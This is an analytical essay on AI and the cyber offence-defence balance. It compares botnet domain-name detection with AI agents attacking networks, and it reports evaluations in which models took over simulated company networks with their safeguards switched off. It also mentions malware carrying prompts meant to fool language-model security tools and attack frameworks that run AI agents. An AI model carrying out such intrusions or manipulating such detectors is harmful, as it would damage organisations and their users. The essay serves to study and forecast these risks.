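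SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025, passed its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. The attackers used the API to store and relay messages and did not need the model's abilities. Like other malware controlled through a legitimate web service, SesameOp could be cut off if the company running the service closed the account.

Reports from 2026 describe broader use of AI. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found attackers using it to research targets, deceive people and develop malware. By May, Google had also reported that AI had sped up work on attack infrastructure, malware that keeps changing its form, and decoy code to confuse defenders. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described a system that attacked known software flaws without human input.

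These companies do not highlight choosing domain names as a use of AI. In March 2026, Recorded Future wrote that AI was "not yet widely observed at the infrastructure layer", which includes domains and control servers, though the company expected attackers to make more use of AI for evasion.

FruitShell, a program listed by Google, is better evidence of attackers targeting a learned detector. It gives an attacker remote control of a machine and contains written prompts intended to get past security tools that use language models. Its author could write these prompts without using a model or any mathematics. Whether or not the prompts work, they show that some attackers will try to fool a learned detector when doing so takes almost no effort.

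CharBot would have taken little more effort, so effort alone cannot explain why malware authors seem to have ignored it. It may also matter that botnet operators get much less feedback than attackers who try to fool language models. Security companies advertise that they use language models to read suspicious code, and anyone can give a model a sample and see how it responds.

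## How far the case carries over to AI against AI in cybersecurity

Most forecasts about AI and cybersecurity concern network intrusions and the software flaws that allow them. None of the forecasts below appears to draw on the contest over generated domain names, so the comparison has to be worked out from the evidence. How well it holds depends on whether the two situations are alike in the ways that mattered in that contest, such as how much attackers could earn by adapting and how soon they learned that they had failed.

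### Forecasts of who gains

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacker's tools get a clear signal of success, because an exploit works or the malware "calls home", and that automated systems handle such signals well. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action helped, and they act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A faulty patch or firewall rule can stop a business from working just as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each step.

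*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar forecast based on the cost of labour. A shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and AI could remove that limit, which would most hurt organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that AI has traditionally helped defenders by extending their reach and speeding up their responses. But it warns that the newest models may now help attackers disproportionately, partly because the best ones are becoming more expensive to run.

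An article in Lawfare argues that AI favours defenders, at least large ones. Big organisations have big networks, which produce more data, and models generally improve with more data. The author therefore expects an "Automation Gap" in the defenders' favour that widens with the stakes, so that AI changes least when states attack well-funded targets. This is compatible with the forecast in *Uplifted Attackers*, which concerns the weakest defenders rather than the strongest.

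Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, expect an attackers' advantage that later fades. Their model covers zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

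zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws to find. If an attacker and a defender each find 10, the defender will probably have found one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with about 9 zero days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. Better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they help the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

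Garfinkel and Dafoe still call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous". Different automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender from the start. They think defence would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. They refer readers to a 2018 article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier on whether that is plausible.

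In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, then asked how AI would change each. He found 44 likely effects, but they differed in which side they helped, and he did not conclude which side AI would favour overall. By the end of that year he was warning that AI-assisted hacking threatened defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

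Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also helps to explain the domain-name case, although they did not design it for that. It predicts a defenders' advantage only where defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Defenders who have recovered a generator can do this because its list of names is finite, and the takedown of Gameover worked this way. A string-only detector leaves defenders well short of full coverage, however large their budget, because flagging every name that a good generator might produce would also flag legitimate ones.

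Both situations arise in AI security. Finding software flaws resembles working through a finite list, since fixing a flaw seldom harms legitimate users, whereas spotting an intruder resembles judging a domain name, since much of what an intruder does looks like ordinary work. AI could therefore favour defenders in finding flaws and attackers in avoiding detection, so a single forecast for the whole field would be misleading.

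### Where attackers did adapt to learned filters

Email filters that learn from examples became common in the early 2000s, and spammers soon tried to evade them. They misspelled words that the filters had learned to associate with spam and padded their advertisements with ordinary text. Later they put the sales pitch into an image, which a text filter could not read. These tricks are about as simple as CharBot's, and spammers used them on a huge scale.

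Spammers had much better reasons to adapt than botnet operators did. Anyone could open an account with a large email provider, send it a test message and see within seconds whether the message reached the inbox. Every sale also depended on getting a message past the filter. And because a few providers handled much of the world's email, one successful trick could get spam to a very large number of people.

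Malware files are a similar case. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that developers of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, depend on getting past antivirus software. If the software stops the program from running, nobody pays. They also cite research published in 2019 that successfully attacked the commercial product Cylance, whose neural network judges files without running them. Criminals had their own ways to test files, such as Scan4you, a paid service that checked a file against dozens of antivirus products without alerting their makers. It closed in 2017 after its operators were arrested.

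It is harder to say how much of this was a response to machine learning, because malware authors had already been disguising their files from older antivirus software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no recorded incident in which a criminal had used gradients. But malware authors certainly worked steadily to get files past detectors, and nobody has shown that they did the same with domain names.

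| | Spam filters | Malware-file classifiers | Detectors of generated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an attacker learns of a block | Test messages to the attacker's own accounts | Tests on a purchased product or a scanning service | A bot goes silent, for any of several reasons |
| What a block costs | The sale | The infection | One name out of many |
| Where the filter runs | Most large email providers | Many companies' and private computers | Some company networks, number unknown |

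The difficulty of evasion cannot explain the contrast. A domain name is the easiest of the three to alter, since it has no code to break and no customer has to read it. Yet attackers did the harder work of disguising files and apparently didn't disguise names, so income and feedback probably mattered more than effort.

The domain-name case therefore looks unusual among contests with learned detectors. It is good evidence that a published attack that takes little effort can go unused for years, but the reasons seem to have been particular to botnets. It doesn't show that attackers will generally ignore AI defences, since spammers did not.

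### Private trials and the number of attempts

A botnet operator could privately test names against a published detector, but would not learn from this which detector a victim used, if any. An attacker looking for software flaws learns much more from a private trial. The attacker can install the same version of a program that the victim runs, and an exploit that works on one copy will often work on the other. AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, can run many such trials.

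Attackers can also use defensive tools for this purpose. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists defensive abilities alongside their uses in attack, and pairs machine-learning threat detection with developing stronger evasion methods. MaskDGA did this on a small scale by training a substitute for the defender's detector. But an attacker has no copy of a particular company's security team to test against, so private trials help more with breaking in than with staying hidden.

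The number of attempts that a success requires changes even more. A bot tries hundreds of names and needs only one to work, whereas an intruder usually has to complete a sequence of steps, any of which a defender might notice. If each of k steps goes unnoticed with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

qᵏ.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each step, an intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed 72% of the time. With a 10% chance, that would fall to 3.4%. A modest improvement in detection at each step can therefore defeat most intrusions, while a similar improvement against individual domain names would still let a bot through.

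Lohn lists the attacker's need to get through every defence as an advantage for defenders, and the attacker's need for only one success as an advantage for attackers. The attackers' advantage applies to a criminal who does not care which company pays. With a 3.4% chance of success at each company, a criminal who attacks 100 has a 97% chance of at least one success, and is in much the same position as a bot with a long list of domain names. The defenders' advantage applies to a spy who wants the secrets of one particular company, and who may also alert that company by failing.

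### Simple methods and the price of sophisticated ones

Botnet operators had simple alternatives to machine learning, such as changing a domain before blocklists caught up. Simple methods also remain the main way into networks, but AI agents now carry them out. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack.

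Attackers used simple methods instead of machine learning in the domain-name case, but in intrusions AI agents can do much of the simple work. Attackers have little need for new techniques while old weaknesses remain open, and they have a clear reason to pay for a machine that looks for those weaknesses all day. The third reading still seems right that attackers don't bother with sophistication, but not that they ignore AI altogether.

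Sophisticated attacks have also become cheaper. Allodi and colleagues attributed attackers' slowness to adopt new exploits to the large fixed cost of developing them, and AI reduces the skilled work involved. According to AISI estimates reported by The Decoder, a test on a simulated network in which a model reads and writes 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had made in a system.

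CharBot took almost no effort to copy, yet no malware is known to have used it, so the ease of an attack technique is only limited evidence that attackers will adopt it. Techniques that make intrusion easier are likely to attract more interest, because breaking into a company can bring in money directly, while a less conspicuous domain name only protects income that the malware's operator already has.

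Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that automating one offensive ability may not lead to many more successful attacks, because other limits, such as fear of retaliation, hold some attackers back. Botnets fit this argument well, since better evasion would not have protected the Gameover botnet from seizure.

Lohn identifies a possible limit of the same kind for AI attackers. If one machine launches too many attacks, defenders will block it, so larger campaigns need more machines in more places. Setting up and maintaining those machines could become a bottleneck, particularly if more attacks give defenders more chances to trace and disrupt them. The domain-name case carries over most directly here, because an attacker who uses AI agents still needs servers and addresses, and seizing those works equally well whether a person or a model gives the orders. Some malware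 also depends on a language model hosted by an outside company, which can cut off access, although an attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

### How quickly defenders learn

Chismon's point about unclear signals also applies to detectors of generated domain names, which raise no alarm when they miss one. His example of a clear signal for attackers is malware that calls home. In a botnet, that signal is clear only when a bot makes contact, because the operator learns very little from a bot's silence.

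Delay does more damage when the attacker is an AI agent. A bot that escapes detection today will usually try more domain names tomorrow, so a defender who counts alerts on each machine gets repeated chances to find it. The best-performing model in AISI's latest test typically needed about 15 hours to take over a simulated company network, so a defender who reviewed alerts once a day would often be too late.

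Defenders get much better feedback when they look for flaws. A company that searches its own software gets the same signal as an attacker, because an exploit either works or fails. The company can also run the search on a test copy, where a mistake harms nobody. Defenders can therefore use AI for this work much as attackers do. Chismon's objection applies again when the fix has to be installed on live machines.

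Lohn writes that installing an update often takes much longer than developing it, because updates can require restarts, interfere with other systems or cause outages if they are faulty. He sees more opportunity for AI in testing updates than in writing them. Detectors of generated domain names were easier to update, since security companies could retrain one model and send it to every customer, and a customer who disliked the results could adjust the detection threshold.

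### A hardened network with nobody watching

The most striking result of late 2026 comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on the network with their cyber safeguards switched off.

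| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. Progress was also very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a smaller and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes fail despite its twelve successes in a row, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a run about one time in twenty. But even 78% would be high for a network with no planted weakness.

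Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to monitor it and respond to attacks, so the result doesn't show whether a model can avoid detection or keep its access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can probably do more than the test required.

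This is the best recent support for the view that attack takes fewer resources than defence, but AISI's models faced no defender who could combine several clues. The experiments behind that view have the same weakness. Peck and colleagues tested CharBot on detectors that saw one name at a time, and a defender who counted alerts on each machine would have done far better. An earlier AISI report acknowledges that its networks at that time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and RAND has called for tests that include active defenders.

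The two cases tested different abilities. CharBot's results were about hiding, whereas Zero Energy's were about getting in, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Thesis9 also rightly objects to comparing the five months of building with the 15 hours of attack, because the five months were spent making a test and are little guide to the work of defending a network.

At $168 per attempt, attacks could be profitable even if defenders stopped most of them. If a watchful security team stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, each success would cost about $16,800 in model usage, which a criminal expecting a $100,000 ransom would be willing to pay. This estimate leaves out servers, the work of collecting the ransom and the risk of arrest, and it assumes access to the model without its safeguards. Even so, botnet operators never had such a large incentive to adopt CharBot.

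### More flaws found, but no matching rise in exploitation

Software companies are finding and repairing flaws much faster than before. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports a speech of 3 November by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

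This appears to support the reading that attackers had little reason to take part. Attackers can learn of an opening from each published flaw, much as malware authors could learn of a weakness in detectors from the CharBot paper, but they do not yet seem to have made much use of these openings. Florêncio and Herley's point that an attack has to pay on average may explain why, since many flaws are in obscure software, are hard to use or offer nothing that an older method doesn't.

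The evidence is early, because attackers had only had a few weeks to exploit the flaws published in the autumn. Horne himself warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He argued that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale.

The most careful study of the question, Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026. It compares 13 of these firms mainly with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage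 points, about two-thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%.

Mosk interprets the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit as defenders finding flaws first. The largest fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, which fits his interpretation. But he also reports that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall in the share comes from the increase in disclosures. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves even though attackers have lost nothing. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that they hurt them.

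That is still a success for defenders, and it supports the view that hardened defences can hold. It also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a defender gains by working through more of a finite list of flaws. Repairing a flaw resembles recovering a domain-name generator, which exposes all of the attacker's future names at once. It is much less like adversarial training, because a hardened detector can still misclassify names, while a repair removes the flaw from every machine that installs it.

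The firms received the model before attackers had anything comparable, but that advantage will not last. Defenders against evasive domain names never had such a lead, because attackers could read the same papers at the same time and copy the published generators.

Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, reacted quickly to Glasswing. Those who had worked only on the treated firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Attackers who search for flaws have a similar reason to move to software that the best models have not yet examined. If they moved, the burden would fall on the slower organisations that *Uplifted Attackers* identifies as a concern.

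### The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it

A flaw that a defender has found remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Mosk notes that a surge of discoveries could overwhelm the people who check and repair the flaws. He cites Anthropic's report that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public.

His finding that repairs did not slow down is only partly reassuring. He studied large technology companies with security staff, and smaller teams may find it harder to keep up. His data covered only disclosed flaws, so a backlog of undisclosed ones could grow without appearing in it. He also could not see whether users installed the repairs.

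A backlog weakens the optimistic part of the Garfinkel and Dafoe model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If defenders fix only a share f of what they find, and neither side has found everything, the formula becomes

zero days = A × (N − f × D) ÷ N.

Finding more flaws helps the defence only once someone fixes them. In an example with 100 flaws, each side finds 50, and 25 of those are found by both. If the defender fixes all of its finds, the attacker is left with 25 flaws it can use. If the defender has fixed only a fifth of its finds, including five that the attacker also found, the attacker can still use 45, not far below the 50 it would have if the defender had never looked.

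Slow repairs favour attackers, but for a different reason than in the domain-name case. CharBot beat detectors because its names resembled legitimate ones. When a software flaw is known, defenders already know about the problem, and attackers benefit only because repairs take time. Retraining a detector is a closer parallel, since the slow steps there were noticing missed names and labelling them. AI has made software flaws much easier to find, so the delay is likely to move to validation, repair and installation.

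More computing power for defenders could therefore have disappointing results for a while, just as Spooren and colleagues found that making neural detectors larger barely improved them. The prospects are better for software, because a model may also learn to write and test repairs. A repair can in principle remove a flaw completely, whereas detection can't be complete when generated domain names closely imitate legitimate ones.

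### The rise in attacks since September

The strongest evidence against carrying over the third reading came at the end of November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents plan and run an intrusion. People built these frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

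The NCSC gave no figures, and part of the rise may come from investigators becoming better at recognising the tools. The rise it describes is in attacks that use AI, not necessarily in attacks overall, since some of these attackers may have replaced older tools. Even so, attackers adopted the agent frameworks within months, whereas malware authors apparently did not use CharBot for years.

Attackers adopted AI agents for ordinary purposes. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses involved were new, that the agents give an attacker no new capability, and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are faster and more thorough than people working unaided, and they are cheap to run on a large scale. Spammers used their tricks in the same way, and the International AI Safety Report found the same pattern in AI attacks in general.

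The agents also leave many traces, which makes them easy to detect for now. An agent that tries every possible entry point on a network leaves a trail much like that of a bot that looks up 500 domain names. A defender can find such a trail by counting alerts on each machine, even with a poor detector. So far, this supports the view that defenders can keep up with attackers if they weigh many clues together. To be harder to detect, an agent would have to make fewer attempts or spread them over a longer time, and would lose some of the speed and thoroughness that made it worth using.

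The NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more emphasis on stealth. Botnet operators had little reason to become stealthier, because they seldom noticed any loss when a detector caught some of their domain names. An intruder who is thrown out of a network loses the ransom and usually knows it at once. Spammers also usually noticed their losses at once, so if companies begin to stop noisy agents in large numbers, attackers will probably respond faster than they did to domain-name detectors.
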